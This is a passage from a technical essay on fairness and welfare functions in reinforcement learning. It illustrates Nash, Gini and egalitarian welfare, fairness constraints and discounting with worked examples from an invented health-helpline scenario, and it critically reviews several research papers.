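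This reply depends on a claim about people that a survey could contradict. If Asha would choose the toss over a guaranteed 4 weeks, her utility is not the logarithm of weeks. Any extra weight on low outcomes would then reflect the designer's concern for the worse-off rather than her attitude to risk, and the theorem would still count against it. The reply also doesn't cover the minimum or generalised Gini welfare. Neither can be written as a sum of separate terms, one for each person, because in both a person's weight depends on how other people are doing.

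Even for Nash welfare, the agent's reward would have to be the sum of logarithms instead of the geometric mean. A fair coin toss between (9, 9) and (1, 1) has an average geometric mean of 5, which is higher than the 3 for a guaranteed (3, 3), although Asha and Ben are both indifferent between the two options.

Another reply is that the theorem holds only if everyone uses the same probabilities. Suppose Asha thinks a new schedule will almost certainly suit her and Ben thinks it will almost certainly suit him. They may both prefer it even though at least one of them is wrong, and the group has no obvious reason to defer to that agreement. Pitis acknowledges that the theorem fails when people use their own probabilities, but suggests applying the agent's probabilities to everyone. The helpline already does this because it uses a single model to forecast how everyone will respond. Its designers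 therefore can't easily use disagreement about probabilities to escape the theorem.

What the theorem establishes is also disputed. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) recount that Harsanyi's results were first praised as contributions to social ethics, and that Amartya Sen later criticised them as hardly relevant to it. The objection is that the theorem's utilities represent choices between risky prospects and may not measure how well off people are. Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that earlier utilitarians had no exact measure of well-being in mind, so he was free to propose one. The theorem gives a designer no direct support for adding up weeks in contact, because they measure neither well-being nor how people choose under risk.

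### Leaving the choice of p until later

The best policy can change abruptly as p changes. Among the three helpline policies, B has the highest p-mean from about p = −13 to p = 0.74. C scores highest below that range and A above it. A charity could therefore move p from −10 to 0.7 without changing which policy is best, but moving it from 0.73 to 0.75 would cut Ben's contact from four weeks to one. A and B both score about 4.49 at the crossover, so comparing their scores there reveals almost nothing about how differently they treat Ben.

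Few people could say whether p should be 0.73 or 0.75. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) propose giving decision-makers a short list of policies, called an α-approximate portfolio, instead of asking them for a value of p. For every p from minus infinity to 1, at least one policy on the list must achieve at least a fraction α of the best possible welfare. In the helpline example, policy B alone is a portfolio for α = 0.9. It does worst relative to the best policy at the two ends of the range. At p = 1 its mean is 4.5 against A's 5, and at minus infinity its minimum is 4 against C's 4.2.

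Their algorithm starts from a low value of p:

p₀ = −ln N / ln(1/α)

where N is the number of people or groups. For two people and α = 0.9, this is about −6.6. At p₀, a policy's p-mean is at most 1/α times its minimum, so the best policy there is good enough for every lower value too. The algorithm then looks for a higher value of p up to which the same policy remains good enough. It doesn't have to check every value in between, because a policy's p-mean never falls as p rises. If the policy's score at the bottom of an interval is at least α times the best score at the top, the policy is good enough throughout. If not, the algorithm halves the interval and tries again. When it has gone as far as it can, it finds the best policy for the new value of p, adds it to the list, and repeats the process until it reaches p = 1.

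Kim and colleagues prove that the length of the list is at most proportional to ln κ / ln(1/α), where κ is the largest possible reward divided by the smallest. The number of people doesn't appear in this limit, although it slightly affects the computing time. The proof requires every reward to be above zero, so it would not cover a helpline whose reward is 0 for a silent week. Adding a small constant to every reward would meet this requirement but could also change which policy is best, as the 12 earlier weeks did.

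They tested the method on a simulated taxi with four routes, on simulated disaster aid for 12 groups of neighbourhoods, and on data from a programme of health calls to mothers in India. The table gives the results for the health calls. Each figure is the welfare achieved with the list as a fraction of the best available, at the value of p where that fraction was lowest.

| Number of policies | Chosen by the algorithm | Best policies for random values of p | Policies chosen at random |
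|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.924 | 0.716 | 0.479 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.941 | 0.545 |
| 7 | 1.000 | 0.953 | 0.667 |

For disaster aid, one policy achieved 0.706 and four achieved 0.998. The taxi results were less regular, with three policies achieving 0.97 but eight achieving 0.87. Kim and colleagues attribute this to randomness in training and the difficulty of finding exactly optimal policies. In all three tests, the algorithm chose from a finite set of policies the researchers had already trained, so "the best available" means the best in that set.

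The full algorithm solved 69 optimisation problems, each for a different p, to find seven policies for the health calls. Another version solves a smaller, fixed number of problems. It starts with the two ends of the range of p, then repeatedly solves for the midpoint of whichever interval its current policies seem to cover worst. With seven problems it reached 0.990 on the health calls, but with five it reached only 0.921 on disaster aid, where the full algorithm reached 1.000 after 62.

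A portfolio leaves fewer policies to choose from. Three policies that Kim and colleagues computed for the health calls differ in how much they help mothers of different ages and levels of education. Someone at the charity still has to pick one, but they can compare what happens to real groups of mothers instead of debating which exponent to use.

### Learning who benefits

Comparing policies in this way assumes that the charity can predict their results. Pardeshi and colleagues consider an agent that already has a welfare function but must learn how much each person benefits from help. In each round, the agent has k identical resources to give to n people, at most one each. Person i gains μᵢ on average from receiving one and nothing otherwise. The agent sets the probability pᵢ that person i receives a resource, and applies its welfare function to the expected gains, μᵢpᵢ.

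Suppose there is one call a week for two people. As before, calls succeed six times out of ten for the person with their own phone and three times out of ten for the person who shares one. If the agent knows these rates, the three main welfare functions lead to different lotteries.

| Welfare function | Chance of the call (own phone, shared phone) | Expected gain for each | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
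| Utilitarian | 100%, 0% | 0.60, 0 | 0.60 |
| Nash | 50%, 50% | 0.30, 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Egalitarian | 33%, 67% | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.40 |

Nash welfare gives both people the same chance of a call, whatever their average gains are. This follows from scale invariance, because doubling one person's gain from a call has the same effect on the product as recording it on a scale twice as large. An agent that uses Nash welfare with equal weights therefore has nothing to learn in this setting. That may appeal to a charity that wants a simple lottery, but evidence about who benefits most would never change who gets a call.

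For other welfare functions, the agent has to balance helping people now against finding out whom it helps most. Pardeshi and colleagues use an optimistic rule. The agent keeps a plausible range for each person's average gain, acts as if each true average were at the top of its range, and updates the ranges after seeing the results. It tends to try people it knows little about, because their ranges are wide. Over T rounds, the total welfare lost compared with the best fixed lottery grows roughly as n + √(nkT), so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. No method could do much better in the worst case.

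At any time, the same ranges give upper and lower limits on the best achievable welfare, because raising everyone's gain can't lower a monotonic welfare function. A charity could check these limits as often as it liked without invalidating the statistics.

In simulations with 50 people and up to 256,000 rounds, the losses grew no faster than the theory predicts. They were generally largest at intermediate numbers of resources, peaking at 20 per round under egalitarian welfare, for example. When there are few resources, each mistake adds little to the loss, and when there are nearly enough for everyone, few mistakes are possible.

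These results rest on the assumption that a person's average gain never changes. On a real helpline, a mother who has just had a call may gain little from another the following week, and one who has been silent for months may have become harder to re-engage. Pardeshi and colleagues suggest that their method could extend to people whose condition changes over time, but they leave that to future work.

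## Turning a welfare function into reward over time

A helpline runs for months, so whether it treats people fairly depends on many weekly decisions taken together. Reinforcement learning, however, trains an agent on rewards that arrive step by step. Applying the welfare function to each week's outcomes and using the result as that week's reward works if the function is a sum, but fails for most other welfare functions. A sum works because adding across people and then across weeks gives the same total as adding in the other order.

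Suppose Asha and Ben each need a call every week to stay in contact, but the health worker can make only one. Whoever gets the call scores 1 for the week and the other person scores 0. Nash welfare, the geometric mean of their scores, is then 0 whichever person the agent picks. If the agent's reward is weekly Nash welfare, it is always 0 and doesn't favour alternating between them. If Nash welfare is instead calculated from each person's total over ten weeks, alternating gives totals of (5, 5) and a Nash welfare of 5, while calling Asha every time gives (10, 0) and a Nash welfare of 0.

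### Why the past matters

Most reinforcement learning methods rely on the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = max over actions a of [r(s, a) + γ · average of V(s′)]

Here V(s) is the best expected return from state s onwards, r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a, and s′ is the next state. The equation lets an agent ignore how it reached its current state. Past rewards add the same amount to the total for every option, so they can't change which option is best.

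When the welfare function is non-linear, the best action can depend on what people have already received. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) gives an example using generalised Gini welfare, with a weight of 0.8 on the worse-off person and 0.2 on the better-off. Two people have received (10, 0), and the agent can add either (0, 10) or (5, 5). On future rewards alone, these options score 2 and 5, so the even split looks better. With past rewards included, the totals are (10, 10) and (15, 5), which score 10 and 7, so the first option is better. If the two people had instead received (0, 10), the totals would be (0, 20) and (5, 15), which score 4 and 7, and the even split would be better.

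### Fair every time or fair on average

Designers also have to decide how the welfare function handles chance. *Expected welfare* applies the function to people's returns in each possible outcome, then averages the results. The *welfare of expected returns* averages each person's return across outcomes first, then applies the function once.

*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the difference with two policies. One yields (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and the other always gives both people slightly less than 0.5. The table uses 0.49 for this amount and adds a third policy that always favours the first person.

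| Option | Expected Nash welfare | Nash welfare of expected returns |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) for certain | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0.49, 0.49) for certain | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The paper favours expected welfare because the other measure can give a high score to a policy that is unfair every time it runs. In the last column, the coin toss scores higher than the near-equal split, even though the toss always leaves somebody with nothing.

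Other researchers apply the welfare function to expected returns, as Siddique and colleagues did in their 2020 work on generalised Gini welfare. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) go further in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, claiming that expected welfare cannot ensure fairness because the welfare function is non-linear. But non-linearity only explains why expected welfare differs from the welfare of expected returns, not which is fairer.

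The economist Peter Diamond made a better argument in a 1967 reply to Harsanyi. Whether we give something to Asha for certain or toss a coin between her and Ben, one person gets it and the other doesn't. Anyone who looks only at results and treats the two people alike must therefore be indifferent between the two methods. Diamond preferred the toss because it gives Ben a chance. That preference conflicts with Harsanyi's assumption that the group ranks prospects by expected utility.

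Diamond's argument supports ranking the toss above a certain (1, 0), as the last column does but the middle column doesn't. The last column also implies that the toss is as good as a certain (0.5, 0.5), which the argument doesn't show. A designer who finds both sides persuasive could average the two columns, which would put the near-equal split first, the toss second and the certain (1, 0) last.

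The choice matters less if the same people face chance many times. If Asha and Ben toss a coin every week for a year, each can expect 26 wins, and the expected Nash welfare of their yearly totals is about 25.7. The case for expected welfare is stronger for a mother who enrols once, for one pregnancy, because her luck can't even out over repeated chances.

An agent that maximises the welfare of expected returns can also reconsider a fair plan halfway through. Once the coin has landed in Asha's favour, the expected returns from that point are (1, 0), and another toss would score higher. An agent that recalculated after each toss would never stop tossing. Siddique and colleagues (2020) show that the best policy for discounted returns can depend on the starting state, so a plan that is best at the outset may not look best later. They prove that this dependence disappears for long-run average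 rewards, provided, roughly, that the agent can move between all the states that matter in the long run.

### Memory and computing time

The two measures also differ in how much an agent needs to remember. In another example from *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, one of n people, chosen at random, first receives a reward of 1. The agent then chooses among n actions, each of which gives 1 to everyone except one person. Everyone ends up with 1 if the agent leaves out the person who was already rewarded. An agent without memory can't tell who that is, so it chooses correctly with probability 1/n. A wrong choice leaves somebody with nothing, which makes Nash welfare 0. The agent's expected Nash welfare is therefore 1/n, or 0.01 for 100 people, compared with 1 for an agent that remembers.

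The forgetful agent can do just as well when the measure is the welfare of expected returns. If it leaves out a person at random, each person has a 1/n chance of receiving 1 at the start and an (n − 1)/n chance of receiving 1 later. Everyone's expected return is therefore 1, and the Nash welfare of those expected returns is also 1. This fits a general result in the 2020 paper by Siddique and colleagues. If a policy may choose at random, some policy that depends only on the current state achieves as high a welfare of expected returns as any policy with memory.

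Siddique, Li and Cao argue that remembering past rewards improves fairness, but they prove only that policies with memory do at least as well as policies without it. They too apply the welfare function to expected returns, so the 2020 result implies that the best policy with memory does no better than the best one without it if the agent may choose actions at random. Memory may still help a learning algorithm that doesn't find the best random policy. In their simulated conservation problem, the algorithm that remembered past rewards achieved higher welfare than a similar one that didn't.

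Expected Nash welfare is also harder to maximise. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* proves this by comparing the task to sharing out objects that can't be split. The agent sees one object at a time and gives it to one of n people, who may value it differently. Its policy is then an allocation of the objects, with the same Nash welfare. Computer scientists already knew that no fast algorithm can guarantee an allocation within a certain margin of the best one, unless a widely held conjecture in their field is false. The same limit applies to the agent, even if nothing in its environment is random.

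Maximising the welfare of expected returns avoids this difficulty because a lottery in effect divides the objects. Giving Asha a 50 per cent chance of an object counts the same as giving her half of it. For problems small enough to write out in a table, fast methods can find the best randomised policy.

### Rewarding changes in welfare

For expected welfare, designers can restore the Bellman equation by adding everyone's accumulated returns to the state. The helpline's state would then record how many weeks each person has been in contact so far, as well as who listened last week. The agent's reward can be the change in welfare:

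reward = W(R + r) − W(R)

Here R is the list of totals before this week, r is this week's vector reward, and W is the welfare function.

Suppose the charity uses generalised Gini welfare, with a weight of two thirds on the lower total and one third on the higher. If the agent calls Asha in the first week, the totals are (1, 0), and welfare and reward are both 1/3. If it calls Ben in the second week, the totals become (1, 1), welfare rises to 1 and the reward is 2/3. Calling Asha again instead would make the totals (2, 0) and give a reward of only 1/3. The agent therefore has an incentive to alternate, which it did not have under the weekly Nash reward.

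These rewards always add up to final welfare minus initial welfare, because each week's closing figure cancels against the next week's opening figure. (Researchers have also rewarded a tax planner in a simulated economy for changes in welfare.)

The cancellation breaks down if the agent discounts the rewards in the usual way. Write W₁ to W_T for welfare at the end of each of T weeks, and suppose it starts at 0. The discounted sum is then

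(1 − γ)(W₁ + γW₂ + … + γᵀ⁻²W_{T−1}) + γᵀ⁻¹W_T

The agent now gets credit for welfare along the way as well as at the end. Suppose welfare starts at 0. One policy raises it to 4 in the first week and keeps it there, while another leaves it at 0 until the tenth week, then raises it to 6. At γ = 0.9, the first policy has a return of 4 and the second about 2.3, so the agent chooses the first even though its final welfare is lower. A charity might want to reward early improvements, but it should do so deliberately.

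Siddique, Li and colleagues describe a way to discount that preserves the cancellation. The agent tracks the accumulated discount and applies it to each person's outcomes before adding them to R. It then sums the resulting changes in welfare without discounting them again, so the total is the welfare of people's discounted returns.

The formula in this construction applies the welfare function to each course of events before taking the average, so the result is about expected welfare. The paper presents the construction as equivalent to maximising its stated objective, the welfare of expected returns. These two quantities generally differ when the welfare function is non-linear and chance affects what people receive.

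They use the construction to adjust an agent that has already learned to maximise total reward. A second network scores each action from the current state and the accumulated rewards, and the system shifts the agent's choices towards higher-scoring actions. In a simulation with four crops in place of four people, the adjustment raised one agent's total reward from 700 to 804, but raised the lowest crop's reward only from 0.01 to 0.03. When the same type of agent was trained on generalised Gini welfare from the start, the lowest crop's reward was 52, but the total was only 483. Training from the start was also unreliable, as an agent using a different learning algorithm left the lowest crop at 0.00.

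### Welfare Q-learning

Standard Q-learning keeps a table with a number for each state and action, which estimates the return that will follow. Welfare Q-learning, the method in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, stores a list of estimates for each state and action, with one entry for each person. It works as follows:

1. Start with everyone's accumulated return, R, at zero.
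2. In state s, choose the action a that maximises W(R + γᶜQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the list of estimates and c is the number of steps taken so far. Occasionally choose at random instead, to keep exploring.
3. Observe the vector reward r and the next state s′.
4. Find the action a* that has the highest welfare in s′, judged only by the estimates in the table.
5. Move Q(s, a) part of the way towards r + γQ(s′, a*).
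6. Add γᶜr to R and return to step 2.

The past affects the choice in step 2 but not the forecast in step 4. In the earlier example, the agent chooses between (0, 10) and (5, 5) after a past of (10, 0), and in step 2 it correctly picks (0, 10). But while planning an earlier move, it forecasts in step 4 that it will pick (5, 5), because that looks better without the past. The agent may therefore avoid a route that would have ended at (10, 10).

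The paper gives a proof that the table converges, but one step looks mistaken. The proof relies on each update bringing any two tables closer together. Suppose two tables differ by only 0.01 and the next state offers returns close to (9, 1) and (1, 9), which have equal Nash welfare. The small difference can make (9, 1) best in one table and (1, 9) best in the other. If γ is close to 1, the update would then push the corresponding estimates almost 8 apart. Even if the table converges, the paper doesn't guarantee that the resulting policy is the best.

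The experiments are more encouraging. In a simulated taxi service, the agent earned a separate reward for each route, and some routes were harder to serve than others. Welfare Q-learning achieved the highest Nash welfare, averaged over 50 runs. Using the best fixed weights on the routes' rewards produced the highest total reward but the lowest Nash welfare, because no choice of weights got every route served. Another method, which switched between policies that each served one route, came close to Welfare Q-learning after a search found the best switching time, 227 steps.

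Switching worked less well in a second test, where the agent collected gold, gems and swords that appeared and disappeared at random, because an agent devoted to one resource ignored others nearby. When the researchers increased the reward for swords, the agent with fixed weights, which had been neglecting them, collected swords and neglected gems instead. The Nash agent kept roughly the same balance as before. However, Welfare Q-learning took longer to learn as the number of rewards grew, which could be a serious problem for a helpline with 100 people.

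### Following the worst-off person's gradient

Policy-gradient methods don't need a table. They adjust the policy's settings in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the objective. In their 2020 paper, Siddique and colleagues adapt these methods to generalised Gini welfare with the update direction

w₁∇J₍₁₎ + w₂∇J₍₂₎ + … + wₙ∇J₍ₙ₎

Here w₁ to wₙ are the generalised Gini weights, J₍₁₎ is the lowest expected return, J₍ₙ₎ is the highest, and each ∇J is the direction in which changing the settings raises the corresponding return. If Asha expects 9 weeks and Ben expects 1, Ben's direction might get a weight of two thirds and Asha's one third. If Ben later overtakes Asha, the weights swap.

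This method directly maximises the welfare of expected returns and can learn a randomised policy. Siddique and colleagues also adapted a method that learns values, but they acknowledge that it maximises expected welfare instead. They treat expected welfare as a lower bound on the intended objective, because averaging outcomes before computing generalised Gini welfare never lowers the score.

Siddique and colleagues tested both value-based and policy-gradient methods. In a simulated conservation problem with sea otters and the abalone they eat, training on generalised Gini welfare produced more even populations but a lower total than ordinary training. The value-based method did well on the conservation problem, but a policy-gradient method had the highest generalised Gini welfare at a simulated four-way road junction. Siddique and colleagues suggest that random choices may have helped at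 the junction because the agent could observe only part of the traffic. Raising the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.99999 hardly changed the result at the junction. A designer who cares about long-run averages may therefore be able to train with ordinary discounting, at least in problems like this one.

### How long to remember

Keeping a running total for each person creates a practical problem. If someone can receive up to 1 at each step, their total could reach 10,000 after 10,000 steps, so the agent keeps meeting states unlike any it has seen before. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose shrinking the old total before adding each new outcome:

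Zₜ = γₚZₜ₋₁ + uₜ

Here uₜ is a person's latest outcome, Zₜ is the discounted total of their outcomes so far, and γₚ is the discount factor for the past. If no outcome exceeds 1, the total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γₚ), which is 100 at γₚ = 0.99. The factor γₚ discounts past outcomes at the same rate as an ordinary discount factor of the same size discounts future rewards.

Kumar and Yeoh tested this with a program that divided two items per step among ten simulated people, two of whom always gained a lot from an item. The reward was 90 per cent change in welfare and 10 per cent immediate gains from the items. With full totals, the agent learned to share fairly when episodes lasted up to 500 steps. At 10,000 steps, it did no better than an agent with no memory. Agents with discounted totals kept learning at every length. A γₚ of 0.9 was enough under Nash welfare, but egalitarian welfare needed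 0.99, because it changes only when the lowest total does.

Each agent trained for one million steps, so the longest setting allowed only 100 episodes. The discounted agents performed adequately under the same limit, so the shorter memory clearly helped. But the other agent used raw totals that kept growing, and it might have done better using the gaps between people instead.

Discounting the past also changes the objective. The changes in welfare then add up to the welfare of the discounted totals, which give recent outcomes the most weight. If the helpline neglects someone for a year and then serves them well, their discounted total will soon look much like that of someone it has always served well.

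Kumar and Yeoh think that some discounting of the past is fair. In one of their examples, one person receives resources alone for ten steps before a second joins. With undiscounted totals and egalitarian welfare, the agent then gives everything to the newcomer until the totals are equal, although the first person took nothing from anyone. Discounting the past shortens this period, but it reduces the weight of real neglect just as quickly. Starting each newcomer's total at the current average would address the late arrival more directly.

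### People with different patience

So far each example has used the same discount factor for everyone. Pitis shows that even a plain sum causes problems if people's discount factors differ. In Pitis's example, a day of play is worth 0.5 and a day of work is worth 0.3. The discount factor is 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work, because the benefits of work last longer. Adding the two values gives the following totals.

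| Plan | Value from today's viewpoint |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then work every day | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same table, so it puts off work again. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst plan of the four. Pitis presents this as one person's procrastination, but the same thing could happen to an agent that serves an impatient person who gains from one action and a patient person who gains from the other.

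Pitis proves that the problem is general. Suppose Harsanyi's assumptions hold, so the group's value is a weighted sum of individual values, and nobody has a weight of zero. Suppose also that the group's preferences are consistent over time, so what it prefers today for tomorrow is what it will still prefer tomorrow. Today, the value of each person's future after one step is discounted by that person's own discount factor, so with fixed weights the group's preferences can stay consistent only if everyone's discount factor equals the group's. If discount factors differ, no reward that depends only on the current state and action can meet all these conditions.

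Pitis solves this by letting the weights depend on the past. After each step, the agent multiplies each person's weight by that person's discount factor. In the example, both weights start at 1, and after one day they are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70. Playing once more before starting work is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.68. The agent therefore starts work as planned, and it needs to store only one extra number for each person.

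The drawback is that the weight shifts steadily towards the patient side, so that after ten days work has about 357 times the weight of play. The first day's plan implied this shift, but people may not want to follow that plan for ever. Pitis therefore suggests moving the weights part of the way back to their starting values at each step. In a version where the agent gradually comes to value an occasional day of play, strict consistency is worth 3.200 from the first day's viewpoint, but the agent plays for one day and then works for ever. One compromise is worth 3.105 by the same measure and eventually lets the agent play every ten days.

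Designers can avoid the problem by using the same discount factor for everyone, as the helpline does. That may be reasonable for a public service, but it overrides how some people would choose to spread benefits over time. Pitis leaves open whether any single discount factor is right for everyone.

### When helping the worst-off first raises the total

The time horizon can also change how a plain sum treats the worst-off. *Policy Design in Long-Run Welfare Dynamics* (Wu, Abebe and colleagues, 2025) compares two rules for a population whose welfare tends to decline without help. One always helps whoever has the lowest welfare. The other, a short-sighted utilitarian rule, always chooses the largest immediate gain in total welfare. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, helping the worst-off leads to higher average welfare in the long run, even if the utilitarian rule is ahead at first.

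This invented example shows how. Asha's welfare is 10 and Ben's is 5, and a charity can help one of them each month. Anyone below 10 gains 3 with help and loses 2 without it. Anyone at 10 or above gains 6 with help and loses nothing without it. Total welfare then changes as follows.

| Month | Largest immediate gain first | Worst-off first |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 15 | 15 |
| 1 | 19 | 18 |
| 2 | 23 | 21 |
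| 3 | 27 | 27 |
| 4 | 31 | 33 |
| 12 | 63 | 81 |

The utilitarian rule helps Asha every month, so she gains 6 while Ben loses 2. The other rule helps Ben for two months, which takes him above 10. After that neither declines, and each month's help adds 6 to the total.

This result depends on neglect continuing to do harm. If welfare can't fall below 0, Ben's welfare stops falling after three months, and the utilitarian rule stays one point ahead permanently. The result also depends on having enough help for everyone who needs it. If three people start at 5 instead of just one person, helping the worst-off first adds 3 to one of them each month while the other two lose 2 each. None of them ever reaches 10, and the utilitarian rule does better.

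The utilitarian rule loses in the original example because it has a one-month horizon, not because it adds up welfare. An agent that compares the two rules by the discounted sum of monthly gains in total welfare will favour helping Ben first whenever γ is above about 0.58, even though it gives his welfare no extra weight.

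## Fairness requirements as constraints

So far, any concern for the worse-off has gone into the formula that scores outcomes. A designer can instead keep a plain total as the objective and add a *constraint*, a condition that the policy must meet even if breaking it would raise the total. The charity might want as many people in contact as possible, provided that at least half of those who share a phone stay in contact.

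### Putting a price on a requirement

A *constrained Markov decision process*, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, adds conditions of this kind to the usual states, actions and rewards:

maximise J(π), subject to Cᵢ(π) ≥ bᵢ for every requirement i

Here J(π) is the expected return of policy π, Cᵢ(π) is the expected return from a separate reward that tracks requirement i, and bᵢ is the lowest acceptable value of Cᵢ(π).

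Ordinary training maximises a single number, so it has no place for a side condition. The Lagrangian method turns the condition into a price:

L(π, λ) = J(π) + λ(C(π) − b)

The price λ is the *Lagrange multiplier*, and C(π) − b is the *slack*, which is negative when the policy breaks the requirement. Training repeats three steps:

1. Improve the policy's score on L at the current multiplier.
2. Measure the slack.
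3. Raise the multiplier if the policy violates the constraint, and otherwise lower it, though never below zero.

Suppose an agent divides its effort between two groups, with a share x going to group A and the rest to group B. The returns are 10x for A and 4(1 − x) for B. The total is highest at x = 1, where A gets 10 and B gets nothing. Requiring a floor of 2 for B lowers x to 0.5, which gives A 5 and B 2, a total of 7. The constraint's multiplier is 1.5, because shifting effort to B lowers the total by 1.5 for every point B gains. Raising the floor to 3 therefore lowers the total to 5.5. In more complex problems, this rate changes as the floor rises, so the multiplier gives only the effect of a small change in the floor.

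Designers can build the price into the reward for each step. Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, do this for a floor α on each group's return over H steps:

new reward = r + Σ λ_g(r · g − α/H), summed over the groups

Here r is the original reward, λ_g is a group's multiplier, and g is 1 if the reward goes to a member of that group and 0 if not. At a multiplier of 1.5, a reward that goes to B is multiplied by 2.5. Any standard learning method can train on the new reward.

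### Floors, gaps and similar people

Much of the research on group fairness limits the gap between groups instead of setting a floor. Satija, Lazaric and colleagues (2023), in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, require

|J_A − J_B| ≤ ε

where J_A and J_B are the groups' expected returns and ε is the largest acceptable gap. They measure these returns with the groups' own reward, which may differ from the decision-maker's. A bank might maximise profit, for example, while applicants want loans. This requirement is a form of *demographic parity*, which in one-off decisions means selecting both groups at the same rate.

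The table applies both kinds of requirement to the earlier example.

| Requirement | Effort for A | A's return | B's return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B gets at least 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Gap of at most 3 | 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| B gets at least 3 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Exact parity | 2/7 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 5.71 |

Other requirements concern how an agent treats similar candidates. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (Reuel and Ma, 2024) describes "smooth fairness", which requires candidates of similar quality to have similar chances of selection. If a call would succeed 31 per cent of the time with one mother and 30 per cent with another, the agent could not always call the first.

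A 2017 rule by Jabbari and colleagues forbids an agent to favour an action unless its long-term value is higher. Learning a near-optimal policy under the exact rule can take exponentially many steps. The rule also does not help group B, because it lets an agent spend all its effort on group A once it has learned that effort there earns more.

### Levelling down

A floor and a gap limit can have different effects when one group is hard to help. Suppose nothing the agent does can raise B's return above 1. A floor of 1 for B takes a quarter of the effort and leaves A with 7.5. A gap limit of 3 holds A down to 4, and exact parity holds A down to 1. B gets 1 in all three cases, so the gap limit and exact parity lower A's return without raising B's, which philosophers call *levelling down*.

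In a simulated grid used by Satija and colleagues, circles and diamonds start equally far from a goal, but the diamonds move erratically and so take longer to arrive. The fair policy sends the circles by a slightly longer route so that both groups take similar times. The groups never interact, so slowing the circles can't speed up the diamonds. Satija and colleagues don't intend the example as a criticism, but they acknowledge that their method can penalise the group that is doing better, and say that improving the other group's results would be ideal.

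Eaton and colleagues prefer to maximise the lowest return. If some policy gives every group the same return, the policy with the highest minimum return gives every group at least that much. A designer can then require that every group receive at least this minimum and maximise the total return under that constraint, which gives (7.5, 1) in the example.

### Requirements met on average, or not at all

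In the original example, the best allocation gives everything to A when the multiplier is below 1.5 and everything to B when it is above 1.5. Training can therefore swing between these two allocations. If it spends half its rounds at each, B's average of 2 meets the floor, but B gets either 0 or 4 in any one round.

Eaton and colleagues' methods have this problem because they produce a mixture of policies that meets the floors on average. To fix it, they count shortfalls without letting surpluses offset them. In the example, the constraint would apply to the average of max(0, 2 − B's return). The swinging mixture has an average shortfall of 1 and fails, while a steady even split passes.

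The remedy still applies the floor to each policy's average return, so a single policy that tosses a coin at the start of every episode and serves only the winning group also meets it. A designer who wants the floor to hold in every episode has to measure the shortfall within each episode before averaging, as with expected welfare.

Some requirements are impossible to meet. If the floor for B is 5 and B can get at most 4, every round ends in a violation and the multiplier rises without limit. The agent ends up giving everything to B and nothing to A, and still misses the floor. Eaton and colleagues cap the multipliers, but if the cap is too low, the agent can ignore requirements it could meet. With a cap of 1, the agent in the example would give everything to A even if B's floor were only 2. A designer who sees a multiplier keep climbing, or stay at its cap while violations continue, should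 therefore check whether the requirement is feasible.

Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019), in *Fairness with Dynamics*, prove that some decision processes have no policy that achieves parity, and that in others the best fair policy has to choose at random. They also show that if people's outcomes depend only on the agent's action, such as whether it offers a loan, the agent can always achieve parity by choosing each action with the same probability for everyone.

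### Groups nobody listed

A requirement protects only the groups the designer names. Suppose the helpline's 100 people are split equally by sex and by whether they have their own phone, and the numbers in contact are as follows.

| | Own phone | Shared phone |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 5 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Women | 25 of 25 | 5 of 25 |

The policy contacts 60 per cent of both men and women, and 60 per cent of people both with and without their own phone. It meets parity on gender and on phone ownership, yet it contacts only 20 per cent of women who share a phone and 20 per cent of men who have their own.

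Listing every combination soon becomes impractical, because d overlapping groupings produce 2ᵈ combinations, or 1,024 for ten groupings. Eaton and colleagues treat the problem as a game between a regulator, which sets the multipliers, and a learner, which trains on the reward adjusted by those multipliers. The regulator finds the group with the worst violation by solving an optimisation problem, so it doesn't have to check each group in turn.

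This is provably efficient for problems small enough to write out in a table. For larger problems, the proof covers groups defined by combinations of attributes and assumes that an ordinary learning method can find the best policy for any given reward. The simpler algorithm tested has no such guarantee of speed. It reached low average violations on simulated networks, where groups were based on each point's number of connections and no demographic data was used.

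The formula adds up the rewards of a group's members, so if every group has the same floor, a small group needs more reward per person than a large one to meet it. The method allows a separate floor for each group, but someone would have to set all 1,024 floors or find a rule for setting them.

The attributes also have to be in the data. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (2024) assumes that group membership stays the same throughout training, and notes that earlier work commonly does so. If people share a disadvantage that nobody recorded, their only protection may be a method that needs no group labels, such as the robust training of Hashimoto and colleagues.

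### When equal decisions do harm

Parity in decisions can hurt the group that it is meant to protect. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied a bank that decides who gets a loan. In their simulation, a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after a default. The expected change is

75ρ − 150(1 − ρ)

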